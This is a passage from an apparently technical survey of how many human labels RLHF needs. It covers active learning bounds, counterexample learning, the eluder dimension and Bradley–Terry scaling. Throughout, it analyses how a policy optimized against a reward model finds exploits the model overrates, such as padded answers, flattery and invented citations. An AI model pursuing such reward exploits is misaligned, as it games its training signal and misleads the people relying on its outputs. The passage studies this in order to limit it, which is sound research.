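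In this worst case, the true rule can get harder as the target error gets smaller. When the rule is fixed, the learner can do better. Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, with error-free labels, any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, for every nontrivial rule and distribution. The interval example shows how both results can be true. If the bad band covers 0.1% of answers, the learner needs about 1,000 labels to find it, but only once, and every further improvement in accuracy takes few labels.

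Finding the best questions is also computationally hard. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses at most about log|H| times as many labels as the best possible algorithm, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. For a million rules, that factor is about 14, ignoring constants. Price and Zhou also showed that improving on this factor is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do it.

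### The noise that remains

People disagree about which response is better, so even the best rule in the class conflicts with some fraction ν of the labels. Suppose the learner wants an error rate within ε of that rule's. Hanneke and Yang proved that this takes at least order

d · ν²/ε²

labels in the worst case, however the learner chooses them.

The reason is that some examples may be close calls. Suppose all the noise comes from one group of examples, a fraction 2ν of the total, on which people prefer one label with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ is small. Choosing the wrong label for the group adds about 4νγ to the error rate, so the learner has to get it right whenever γ is larger than about ε/(4ν). Detecting a bias of γ in a coin takes about 1/γ² flips, which is of order ν²/ε² at that threshold. A learner can direct every question to this group, but it cannot make the answers more consistent.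 Having several such groups multiplies the number of labels needed, which is where d comes from.

A passive learner needs more labels because only a fraction 2ν of its labels fall in the ambiguous group. It needs on the order of d·ν/ε² labels in total, so choosing the questions reduces the number by a factor of about 1/ν. Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other 73% of the time, as they would if each gave the majority answer 84% of the time. That suggests a ν of about 0.16 and a roughly sixfold saving. At ε = 0.01, the noise term is about 260 labels per unit of d with active learning and 1,600 with passive learning.

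*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that every class can achieve this saving under arbitrary noise, which had been unclear for years. Earlier general bounds multiplied the main term by θ or a similar factor, which the new algorithm removes. So even a class with an infinite star number gains from active learning when labels are noisy, though the gain is usually a modest multiple rather than exponential.

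The noise term is probably too pessimistic for blatant exploits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if an exploit is four points worse than the alternative, people will choose it only 2% of the time.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes a linear reward, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features. A language model's internal activations can serve as these features. The work also usually assumes that people choose between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula or something like it. Each label gives information about the weights, which are the same for every response.

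Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) showed in *Active preference optimization for sample efficient RLHF* that, under this model, the common practice of picking prompts uniformly at random can produce a policy that falls short of the best one by a constant amount if there are fewer labels than prompts. For example, if one prompt out of 10,000 depends on a feature that no other prompt has, there is a 61% chance that nobody has labelled it after 5,000 random draws. An active learner can tell from the features that the prompt is unusual and ask about it straight away, which was impossible with the hidden interval.

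This result depends on measuring the shortfall on the worst prompt, because a failure on one of 10,000 prompts would hardly affect the average. Das and colleagues' method, APO, labels the comparison whose score gap is most uncertain under the current model. Its worst-prompt shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√M, where M is the number of labels, so reducing it to Δ takes on the order of d²/Δ² labels.

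In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) obtained the same expression for a learner that handles a stream of random prompts. For each prompt, their algorithm picks two responses and asks for a label only if it is uncertain enough about the difference between their scores. The number of labels stays at order d²/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors, no matter how many prompts arrive. Here Δ is the smallest gap, over all prompts, between the best response and any worse one. The algorithm needs to know Δ in advance, although a developer could try several values.

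The bound holds because only a limited number of comparisons can differ much from those already labeled. Let u measure how far a comparison's features point in directions that earlier labels have not covered. The uncertainty about the score gap is about √d · u, and the algorithm skips the label if this is below Δ. Each comparison it does label therefore has u² of at least Δ²/d. Because there are only d directions to cover, these u² values add up to at most about d, again apart from a logarithm. Dividing d by Δ²/d gives a maximum of about d²/Δ² labels.

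This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, so a linear reward avoids the exponential number of labels that independent rewards require. The number of labels can still be large. With 1,000 features and a Δ of 0.1, d²/Δ² is 100 million. For free-form text, Δ could also be extremely small, since someone can nearly always make a good answer very slightly worse.

In practice, Ji and colleagues' savings were much less than exponential, but they needed far fewer labels than the bound. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. They used labels where the model was uncertain and the model's own predictions elsewhere. With about half the labels, the model matched one trained by the standard version of the same method.

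### Labelling the comparisons that are still undecided

Whether a comparison needs more labels depends on the size of the estimated gap between the two responses as well as its uncertainty. If the estimate is 5 ± 3, the better response is already clear. An estimate of 0.1 ± 0.5 is more precise but leaves the order open. Zhao and Jun (2026) built two algorithms on this observation in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They assume a linear reward and a fixed pool of comparisons with no exact ties. Their goal is a reward model that, with high probability, picks the better response in every comparison.

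Their simpler algorithm always collects the next label for the comparison whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose there are d comparisons with no features in common, and all have a gap of 1 except one with a gap of Δ. A method that tries to make all the estimates equally precise, as APO does, needs order d/Δ² labels. The simpler algorithm needs order d + 1/Δ², because it stops collecting labels for the easy comparisons. With d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

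The label count of their other algorithm depends on the particular problem through

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of the largest (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

ρ* is the ratio for the hardest comparison in the pool when labels are divided among the comparisons to make that ratio as small as possible, with the variance calculated for a total of one label. Zhao and Jun proved that if no true gap exceeds two points, any reliable algorithm needs at least 0.84ρ* labels, times a factor that grows with the required confidence. For gaps of up to five points, the proven minimum falls to 0.05ρ* times the same factor, so the guarantee of being close to optimal is much looser.

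This guarantee also covers only the leading term. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that, by its formula, requires more than 200 million labels for 100 features, 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence. In their synthetic tests, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that needs only five warm-up labels per feature.

They tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training only a linear layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model. On average over 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than random labelling and four other selection methods, including APO. They also used the reward models for best-of-8 sampling, with two larger reward models as judges. Both judges favoured the algorithm's selections at every labelling budget, although some confidence intervals included zero.

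Best-of-8 is a weak optimizer, with a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats. An algorithm that focuses on undecided comparisons may also be poorly suited to a stronger optimizer. Confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm to a policy, but confidently overrating a bad response can do a lot. Zhao and Jun say it is an open question how reward-model accuracy affects the final policy.

### When the optimizer moves the inputs

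The classical bounds measure error on a fixed distribution of examples. The first active learning algorithm to handle arbitrary noise, from Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), assumes only that this distribution is fixed. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) allows several distributions, but the learner can sample from all of them. An optimizer breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution because, after people have labelled the policy's responses, it changes which responses the policy writes.

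The bounds are simple to adjust for best-of-n. The selected response is one of n draws from the starting policy, so a kind of response that the policy writes with probability ε can make up at most a fraction nε of the selected responses. Reducing the reward model's error rate on the starting policy's responses to 0.01/n is therefore enough to keep its errors below 1% of the selected responses. The table applies this adjustment to the cutoff example and the noise term, leaving out constants.

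| Responses drawn (n) | Error rate required | Cutoff, chosen labels | Cutoff, random labels | Noise term per unit of d, chosen labels, ν = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 7 | 100 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 17 | 100,000 | 260 million |
| 60,000 | 1 in 6 million | 23 | 6 million | 900 billion |

In the best case, active learning reduces the number of labels needed from exponential in the KL budget to linear. The number becomes exponential again if noise affects the responses that the optimizer selects, and it can be exponential even without noise if the star number is infinite.

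Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. With a KL budget of K nats, a policy can shift entirely to responses that together had a probability of e^(−K) under the starting policy. At the summarization policy's 250 nats, that probability is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸. No realistic pool of responses from the starting policy would contain any of these, so an active learner choosing questions from that pool could not ask about them.

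The bounds for linear rewards avoid part of this problem, because accurate weights give accurate scores for any response. But this works only if the reward is still linear in the same features on unlabelled responses. In the length example, no choice of labels on answers of 50 to 200 words would have revealed the reward model's mistake at 400 words.

The optimizer can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed to find exploits. In the interval example, the learner used nearly all its labels to find the first bad answer, but an optimizer finds bad answers without any labels if the reward model overrates them. In the length example, 63% of the answers that best-of-1,000 returned were exploits. Labelling two of them would reveal at least one exploit 86% of the time, while labelling random answers would take about a thousand labels on average to find one. The number of labels needed to correct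 the others depends on how the reward model generalizes from the first.

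## When does correcting one exploit also correct others?

After people label an exploit, the developers refit the reward model and run the optimizer again, which may or may not find another response that the new reward model overrates. Learning theorists studied this kind of loop decades before RLHF, and their results limit how many rounds it can last for different kinds of reward model.

### Learning from counterexamples

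*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner that tries to identify an unknown rule from a known class by guessing. A teacher accepts the guess if it is right. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample, an input on which the guess and the true rule disagree, and the learner guesses again. Each guess is called an equivalence query. In RLHF, the guess is the reward model, the optimizer finds the counterexample, and a person labels it.

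Suppose that exactly one of N responses to a prompt is good, and that the reward model always picks one response as the good one. The policy writes that response, and a person rejects it. The label rules out that response but gives no information about which of the others is good, so the reward model may need N − 1 corrections. In Angluin's version of this example, the responses are strings of n binary digits and the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses, about a million for n = 20.

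A learner can do much better by predicting whatever most of the rules in its version space predict. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of these rules, so a class of N rules takes at most log₂ N counterexamples. In the example, the learner predicts that every response is bad, because only one rule in N labels any given response good. The only possible counterexample is the good response, which identifies the correct rule.

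An optimizer would never supply that counterexample. It searches for high scores, so it finds responses that the reward model overrates and misses those it underrates. Angluin calls a query that returns only overrated examples a subset query, and showed that adding subset queries does not reduce the 2ⁿ − 1 guesses. A reward model that rates every response as bad has no exploits, but a policy can't learn anything from it. To find the good response from exploits alone, developers would have to try the responses one by one.

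### The best way to refit

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, worked out how few mistakes a learner can guarantee when an adversary chooses the inputs. In each round, the adversary picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. The adversary can continue as long as at least one rule in the class being learned fits all the labels it has given. The number of mistakes it can force on even the best learner is now called the Littlestone dimension.

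The best learner uses a refined majority vote. It calculates how long the game could continue under each of the two possible labels and predicts the label that allows the longer game, so a mistake leaves the shorter one. Littlestone also showed how to convert any learner in this game into one that learns from counterexamples, and vice versa, with the number of mistakes and the number of counterexamples differing by at most one. If developers refit the reward model in the best possible way, the number of corrections needed in the worst case is therefore within one of the Littlestone dimension.

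Two ways of refitting a reward model can both fit every label collected so far, yet need very different numbers of labels to correct the same error. Suppose longer answers are better up to some cutoff between 200 and 1,000 words, and that the reward model is right about everything except the cutoff, which it puts at 1,000. The policy writes 1,000-word answers, and people call them padded. If refitting lowers the cutoff only as far as that label requires, to 999 words, the policy next writes 999-word answers. With a true cutoff of 200, this takes 800 corrections. Ten labels are enough if each refit instead moves the cutoff to the middle of the range that the labels still allow.

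The general guarantee is almost useless for a neural network. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ of the number of rules in it. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so this bound guarantees only that 112 billion corrections would be enough. A useful guarantee has to use some structure in the class.

### The eluder dimension

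Littlestone's game has only two labels, but a reward model can be slightly or badly wrong. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy proposed a measure for classes of functions with numerical values, the eluder dimension, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They compare the problem to a politician who hides her true position from reporters, but must tell them something each time that could not be worked out from her earlier statements. The eluder dimension measures how long she can keep her position hidden this way.

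Formally, let F be a class of reward functions. A response x is ε-independent of earlier responses x₁, …, xₙ if F contains two functions f and g for which

√(Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε and f(x) − g(x) > ε

That is, the two functions nearly agree on all the earlier responses but differ noticeably on the new one, so the earlier labels do not determine its score. The eluder dimension E(ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which every response is ε′-independent of those before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

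*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), by the same two researchers, uses this measure to limit how often a model that fits past data can be wrong. The learner sees a noisy score for each response and finds the function in F with the smallest squared error. It treats another function as plausible if the squared differences between the two, summed over past responses, come to at most β. This allowance for noise is large enough that the true reward is very likely to be plausible. Call a response uncertain if two plausible functions differ by more than ε on it. Then, whatever responses come up and in whatever order,

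number of uncertain responses ≤ (4β/ε² + 1) · E(ε)

As long as the true reward is plausible, a reward model that fits the data can be wrong by more than ε only on uncertain responses. The bound therefore also limits how many exploits the model can overrate by more than ε.

The proof sorts the uncertain responses into batches, placing each in a batch of which it is independent and starting a new batch only when no existing one will do. Two plausible functions differ by more than ε on the latest uncertain response, x, but their squared differences on past responses add up to at most 4β. On any batch that x depends on, the squared differences between these two functions must add up to more than ε², so x can depend on at most 4β/ε² batches. There are therefore at most 4β/ε² + 1 batches, and by definition none can hold more than E(ε) responses. Multiplying the two gives the bound. When labels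 reveal true rewards exactly, β is zero and the bound is E(ε).

Accuracy on a test set can't replace this count. Russo and Van Roy give an example in which only one of N responses is good. A model that calls every response bad is wrong about only one, and the VC dimension is 1. But the eluder dimension is N, because learning that one response is bad leaves nearly all the others uncertain. They explain that the VC dimension depends on whether a label could determine others, while the eluder dimension depends on whether it will. This difference matters in RLHF because the optimizer chooses which responses the reward model has to score.

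### Three reward models

Suppose a policy can produce 10,000 padded answers, the reward model overrates all of them, and each correction reveals the exact true reward of one answer.

If the reward model is a lookup table with a separate score for each of 10,000 answers, correcting one score leaves the other 9,999 unchanged. The policy then moves on to the next answer, so the process takes 10,000 corrections. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that no class of reward models needs more, because the eluder dimension cannot exceed the number of possible inputs.

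If the score is a weighted sum of 20 features, at most 20 corrections are needed. If an answer's features are a linear combination of those already corrected, the earlier labels determine its score, so it can't be an exploit. Each new exploit must therefore add a new direction, and there are only 20. If the model fits the earlier labels only approximately, small errors in the weights can add up to a large error on an answer that depends heavily on a poorly measured direction. This is why the eluder dimension of a linear class with 20 features is of order 20·log(1/ε), which is 92 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

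In the third reward model, the only error is the length bonus from the earlier example, which gives a 400-word answer 4 points instead of 0. That answer is 200 words too long, so the slope past 200 words is off by 2 points per 100 words. If the developers refit only that slope, changing it from +1 to −1 point per 100 words, they correct the scores of all padded answers.

| Reward model | Exact corrections needed | Order of E(0.01) |
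|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Linear, 20 features | 20 | 92 |
| One length bonus | 1 | 5 |

People's comparisons are less informative than exact corrections. If 88% of people chose a 200-word answer over a 400-word one, the majority of three labels would be right 96% of the time, which is enough to show the direction of the error. Measuring the reward gap between the two answers with a standard error of half a point would take about 40 labels.

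### From corrections to labels

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) extended this kind of bound to comparisons. Its method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the policy produces a trajectory (a complete run of behaviour, such as a response), the method checks how much these functions differ on the reward gap between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they differ by less than 2ε₀, any of them can supply the score. Otherwise, people compare the two trajectories m times, and the method estimates the gap from the share of wins and discards the functions that no longer fit.

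Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, people have to compare at most as many trajectories as the eluder dimension of the reward class at scale ε₀. (They first add an unknown constant to every reward function, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.) This number does not grow with the amount of reinforcement learning. The method also catches errors before they can affect training, because it collects labels whenever the plausible functions disagree. For a large neural network, though, finding the two plausible functions that disagree most would be hard.

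The number of labels is much larger than the number of trajectories because each comparison must be repeated to average out the noise. The number of repeats is of order E/(ε₀²α²), where E is the eluder dimension and α is the smallest slope of the curve relating score gaps to choice probabilities. The total number of labels is therefore of order E²/(ε₀²α²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features, an ε₀ of 0.1 and gaps of up to one point, E is about 46 and α is about 0.2. People would have to judge 46 comparisons about 120,000 times each, which is more than 5 million labels.

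Much of this comes from the method of proof. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses one label per comparison. Its label count grows linearly with the eluder dimension, but it also depends on the number of candidate reward functions and on how hard the environment is to learn. Wang and colleagues doubt that the same person would judge several copies of a pair independently, so repeating a comparison may be less informative in practice than in theory.

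Because of the slope α, large gaps take many labels to measure. For gaps of up to four points, the smallest value of α is about 0.018, and m rises more than a hundredfold. People nearly always reject a blatant exploit, so a few labels are enough to show that it is bad, but measuring how bad takes many. If people always choose the better option, no number of labels is enough to measure the size of a gap. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. The labels fit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 as well as 1, 0 and −0.5. Given a choice between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two, a policy should take the middle outcome under the first set of rewards and the coin flip under the second.

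### When a correction carries over

A correction generalizes when the exploits share the features through which the reward model errs and the class of reward models is constrained on those features. For a linear model, a simple formula shows how far. Suppose the model overrates a response with features x by e points, and refitting makes the smallest change to the weights that removes the error. The score of another response, with features x′, then falls by

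e · (x · x′)/(x · x)

where the dot means multiplying matching features and adding up the results. A response with the same features gets the full correction, and a response with no features in common gets none.

Both parts of the condition are necessary. Padding, flattery and invented citations may each earn undeserved reward through a different feature, in which case each needs its own correction even if the reward model is linear. The 10,000 padded answers all share excess length, but if the reward model were a lookup table, correcting one wouldn't correct the others, because a lookup table can score each answer independently.

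The constrained reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, as Wang and colleagues assume. If a reward model can only score length with a straight line, correcting 400-word answers may turn the slope negative. The model then scores 50-word answers above 200-word ones, the policy exploits that, and the next correction pushes the slope back up. No number of corrections can fix both errors, because a straight line can't penalize both answers that are too short and answers that are too long.

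A correction can also generalize to good answers. A careful 400-word answer may share many features with a padded one, so a penalty for padding may lower its score too. The policy will then avoid such answers, so labels on its output won't reveal the mistake.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

All these counts assume the worst possible sequence of exploits. A real optimizer doesn't select exploits to maximize the number of corrections, and it can reach only some of them. This limited reach certainly helps, because restricting the set of responses can lower the eluder dimension but never raise it. If the policy can reach only 500 of the 10,000 padded answers, even a lookup table needs only 500 corrections.

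The first point is weaker than it looks. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies milder counterexamples, motivated by deployed systems such as language models that developers revise after users flag bad responses. It calls a source of counterexamples symmetric if swapping the guess and the true rule would not change which counterexample it returns. A source that returns a random input on which the two disagree is symmetric, and so is one that returns the simplest such input. The paper proves that, for any finite class and a symmetric source, the average number of guesses a learner needs is on the order of the Littlestone dimension, even if every guess must come from the class.

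In the example with one good response, the guess and the truth disagree about two responses, the guessed one and the good one. A random choice between them returns the good one half the time, so the learner needs about two counterexamples on average instead of up to N − 1. In general, when two rules disagree on an input, at most one of the two labels can leave Littlestone's game as long as before. Symmetry prevents the source from consistently favouring that label, so a learner can shorten the game at least half the time by randomizing its guesses suitably.

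The theorem doesn't apply to exploits found by optimization, because an optimizer is not symmetric. In this example it always returns the guessed response, as the worst-case adversary does. With the lookup table, ordinary reward maximization similarly works through the overrated answers one by one. The theorem could apply if people compared each exploit with the truly best response, because swapping the reward model and the true reward would give the same pair. In the example, one such comparison would identify the good response. Developers don't have the truly best response. An expert's answer might serve as a substitute, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, and it also assumes noise-free labels.

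Braverman and colleagues also propose a count for a source with limited reach. The source checks inputs in a fixed or random order, and the count is the number of corrections needed before the first counterexample appears at position n or later. This resembles the number of corrections needed before best-of-n stops finding exploits, although best-of-n picks the highest score rather than the first error. For a finite class, the count is on the order of the Littlestone dimension for every n. They leave classes with infinite Littlestone dimension as an open problem.

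### Simple explanations

The other reason for optimism is that pretrained networks may tend to learn simple rules. After training on a few padded answers that raters rejected, a network might learn a general rule against padding before it memorizes the individual answers.

Majority voting makes this idea precise. Each rule gets a weight, with larger weights for simpler rules and a total of 1, and the rules vote in proportion to their weights. Each mistake eliminates the rules that voted for it, which hold at least half of the remaining weight, while the true rule is never eliminated. If the true rule starts with weight w, the vote makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is 19 mistakes, however many complicated rules the class contains.

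Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, achieves something similar without listing the rules. Suppose a response is bad if it has any of k faults, which are an unknown subset of n features. Winnow gives every feature a weight of 1 and calls a response bad if the weights of its features add up to more than n/2. When it misses a bad response, it doubles the weights of that response's features. When it wrongly rejects a good one, it sets the weights of that response's features to zero. It makes at most 2k·log₂ n + 2 mistakes. With three faults, that limit is about 60 for 1,000 features and 120 for a million. For the older perceptron algorithm, the number of mistakes appears to grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. At most k·log₂ n of Winnow's mistakes are exploits, meaning bad responses that it missed.

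A preference for simple rules does not guarantee that correcting one exploit also corrects others, because a learner that always adopts the simplest rule that fits may eliminate only one rule with each correction. If a million simpler rules come before the true one, it could need a million corrections, while a weighted vote among the rules would need about 20. Refitting produces a single network, and no theory yet establishes whether fine-tuning a pretrained network behaves more like the vote or more like trying rules one at a time. Also, a vote can't always be turned into a reward model. Braverman and colleagues point out that majority votes on pairs can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

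The simplest explanation of a label may also be wrong. "Long answers are bad" is simpler than "padding is bad", and both fit the label on a 400-word padded answer. If the policy responds by writing only short answers, its exploits won't distinguish between the two explanations.

The eluder dimension can greatly overestimate how many corrections are needed. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* notes that guarantees based on it are sometimes too loose. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a single artificial neuron, for which the eluder dimension is exponential but a different algorithm does better. So a small eluder dimension guarantees that a few corrections are enough, but a large one does not prove that a developer needs many.

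To apply that guarantee to a language model, someone would have to show that its reward model behaves like a member of a small class on the responses the policy can reach. If fine-tuning only reweighted a modest number of pretrained features, the linear bound would apply, and the number of corrections would depend on those features rather than on the billions of weights. Without such a result, the only general limit on the eluder dimension is the number of reachable responses, as it is for a lookup table.

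## When does the number of labels grow exponentially, and when is no number enough?

The eluder dimension limits how many responses a reward model can score wrongly while still fitting its past labels. For a linear reward model with 20 features, it is of order 92 at an accuracy of 0.01. Applying one of the simplest nonlinear functions in machine learning to the same 20 features raises it to about 95 trillion. Theorists have found several other cases where the number of labels needed grows exponentially, and some where collecting more labels doesn't help at all. These cases have different causes, so they need different remedies.

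### One neuron is enough

The nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A reward model made of a single ReLU scores a response with features x as

r(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Picture each response's features as a point on the surface of a sphere. If b is negative enough, the reward is zero everywhere except in a small cap around the direction of w.

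Li and colleagues used these caps to prove that

E(ε) ≥ (R/4ε)^(d/2)

where d is the number of features and R limits the size of the weights. They pick a large set of points on the sphere, spaced widely enough that a cap centred on one point doesn't reach any other. For each point there is a neuron that gives it a reward of ε and gives all the others zero. Suppose people label the points one at a time and find each of them worthless. Those labels still fit a neuron whose cap is centred on any point not yet tried. The number of points that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with its dimension. With 20 features and R = 1, the bound is about 9,500 for ε = 0.1 and 95 trillion for ε = 0.01. Choosing the order of the labels doesn't help, because each one still rules out only one cap.

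A large eluder dimension alone does not prove that a developer needs many labels, but a separate result does here. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d−2) tries to get within ε of the best reward, even if every try reveals the exact reward. With d = 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁸ tries, ignoring constants.

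This seems to contradict *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, which gives the single neuron as a case where a better algorithm avoids the exponential. The sign of the reward probably explains the difference. The eluder dimension is exponential whether the neuron adds to the reward or subtracts from it, but the problem is easier when it subtracts. The reward is then flat except for a dip on the small cap, so nearly every response is already the best possible and the policy only has to avoid the cap. Dong and colleagues' lower bound is for the case where the neuron adds to the reward and the policy has to find a hidden peak.

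A reward model can have peaks that the true reward lacks. Dong and colleagues also studied a case in which the true reward is linear but the reward model is a two-layer network. They analysed UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that always tries the response with the highest score under any network that fits the data so far. UCB needs exponentially many tries because there is always another such network with a peak at an untried response. Each of those peaks is an exploit, and each label removes only a tiny fraction of them. The true reward is simple here, so all the difficulty comes from what the reward model can represent. Ordinary RLHF fits one network and doesn't search for the most optimistic one, so it may avoid this problem, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

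Nonlinearity alone doesn't make the number of labels grow exponentially. Li and colleagues describe a reward that multiplies an unknown subset of features, each equal to +1 or −1. With 20 features, this class would need more than 1,000 dimensions to be written as a linear model or an increasing function of one, yet its eluder dimension is at most 20. Any two different rules in the class disagree on exactly half of all responses, so an error can't be confined to a small fraction of them, as it can with a ReLU.

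One remedy is to replace the ordinary ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a gentle slope in place of the flat region, so every label provides some information about which direction increases the reward. If that slope is a tenth of the slope on the other side, Li and colleagues' bound for the 20-feature example at ε = 0.01 falls from 95 trillion to on the order of 9,200. This works only for a single neuron. Dong and colleagues point out that a few leaky ReLUs in a two-layer network can reproduce an ordinary one, so the number of labels grows exponentially again.

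The other remedy is to look only for a local maximum, a response that no small change would improve, as Dong and colleagues' algorithm ViOlin does. It alternates between climbing the model's predicted reward and refitting the model, and it trains the model to predict the slope and curvature of the true reward near the current response. The number of tries depends on how complex the class of reward functions is and does not grow with the number of input dimensions. For a two-layer network, the total shortfall from a local maximum over T tries is of order T^(3/4)/ε². An average shortfall of 0.1 with ε = 0.1 would take about a trillion tries, so the guarantee is impractical even without exponential growth.

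ViOlin also needs exact numerical rewards, because it estimates slopes from tiny differences in reward that noise would hide. Dong and colleagues proved that with noisy rewards, even a very small class can require a number of tries proportional to the dimension, and human comparisons are noisier still. A local maximum may also be worth very little. If the true reward is flat except for a hidden peak, every response in the flat region is a local maximum.

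### When one response nearly always wins

Labels can also carry little information because the outcome is too predictable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is R points worse than its opponent wins about once in e^R labels, or about 1 in 150 for a gap of 5 points and 1 in 22,000 for a gap of 10.

Suppose response A is 10 points better than a poor answer, and B is 11 points better. The poor answer beats A once in 22,000 labels and beats B once in 60,000. To learn from these upsets which response is better, with 97% confidence, people would have to compare each one with the poor answer about 280,000 times. If people compare A with B directly, B wins 73% of the time, and the majority of 15 labels is right 97% of the time.

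Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace an exponential factor in earlier guarantees to the difficulty of estimating large reward gaps from win rates. A reward model learns the gap between two responses from how often one beats the other. The error in the estimated gap is roughly the error in the win rate divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. At a large gap R, the slope is about e^(−R), so a small error in the win rate becomes a much larger error in the estimated gap. Many algorithms make this worse by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the starting policy. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels stop showing which of its responses are best.

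The SE-POPO algorithm replaces the opponent as training goes on. It works in about R_max stages, where R_max is the range of rewards in points. Within a stage, every comparison is between a response from the current policy and one from a frozen opponent. The policy produced by the end of the stage becomes the next opponent.

The opponent improves by at least a constant amount at each stage. The best possible response would almost always beat a weak opponent. After enough labels, the current policy wins almost as often, so it must be clearly better than the opponent. By the last stage, the opponent is good enough that the comparisons are close again. Chen and colleagues proved that once a response beats the opponent by no more than a point, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate. That factor grows linearly rather than exponentially with the range of rewards.

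The total number of labels is of order d·R_max⁷/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features and that the true reward is among the candidates, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes in an appendix. The seventh power makes the bound too large to be a usable estimate. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, and it exceeds e^(R_max) until R_max passes 21. The result shows that exponential growth is avoidable, which earlier researchers had doubted.

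Chen and colleagues tested the underlying idea on Llama 3 8B with a simulated labeller. They ran three rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, and used fresh labels each round. The final policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each comparison came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. After two rounds the win rates were nearly identical, but the average reward was already higher when both responses came from the current policy (−3.35 against −4.09). In their table, this order is reversed for the third round. That conflicts with both their discussion and their main results, so the two third-round entries are probably swapped.

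The full algorithm added less. On new prompts similar to those used in training, its win rate after three rounds was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary repeated DPO. Its answers were also slightly longer.

A few labels are enough to expose blatant exploits, so large gaps matter less when correcting them. The number of labels needed grows exponentially when developers must rank good responses but have only compared them with bad ones.

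Real labellers also make careless mistakes, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves out. A labeller who clicks the wrong button once in 200 labels produces about 110 times as many upsets as the model predicts for a 10-point gap. Extra labels would then mostly measure carelessness, so a closer opponent helps even a developer who can afford millions of labels.

### Behaviour the labels never show

A KL budget of K nats lets a policy switch entirely to behaviour that had a probability of e^(−K) at the start, and offline labels may contain no example of that behaviour. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem as K grows. Its third column assumes a dataset of 65,000 comparisons (130,000 responses), about the size of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization dataset.

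| KL budget K (nats) | Starting probability | Chance that 65,000 comparisons include it | Comparisons for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | over 99.9% | 51 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 99.7% | 7,600 |
| 15 | 1 in 3.3 million | 3.9% | 1.1 million |
| 20 | 1 in 490 million | 0.03% | 170 million |

This exponential has a different source from the one in Aouad and colleagues' law for fixed datasets, which came from assuming that a label gives no information about other responses. Here one label might teach the reward model everything about the behaviour, but nobody ever collects that label. The reward model could still score the behaviour correctly if the behaviour shares features with responses that people did label. The table shows only when the developer has to rely on those shared features.

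Labels collected during training reveal unseen behaviour that the reward model overrates, but not good behaviour that it underrates, because training does not push the policy towards it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved how bad this can get with only two possible responses. The starting policy hardly ever writes the better one. In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, gets a label and retrains on all the labels so far. Let β be the strength of the KL penalty, so that a small β allows the policy to move far. Xie and colleagues showed that for up to

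T = ½ · exp(1/(8β))

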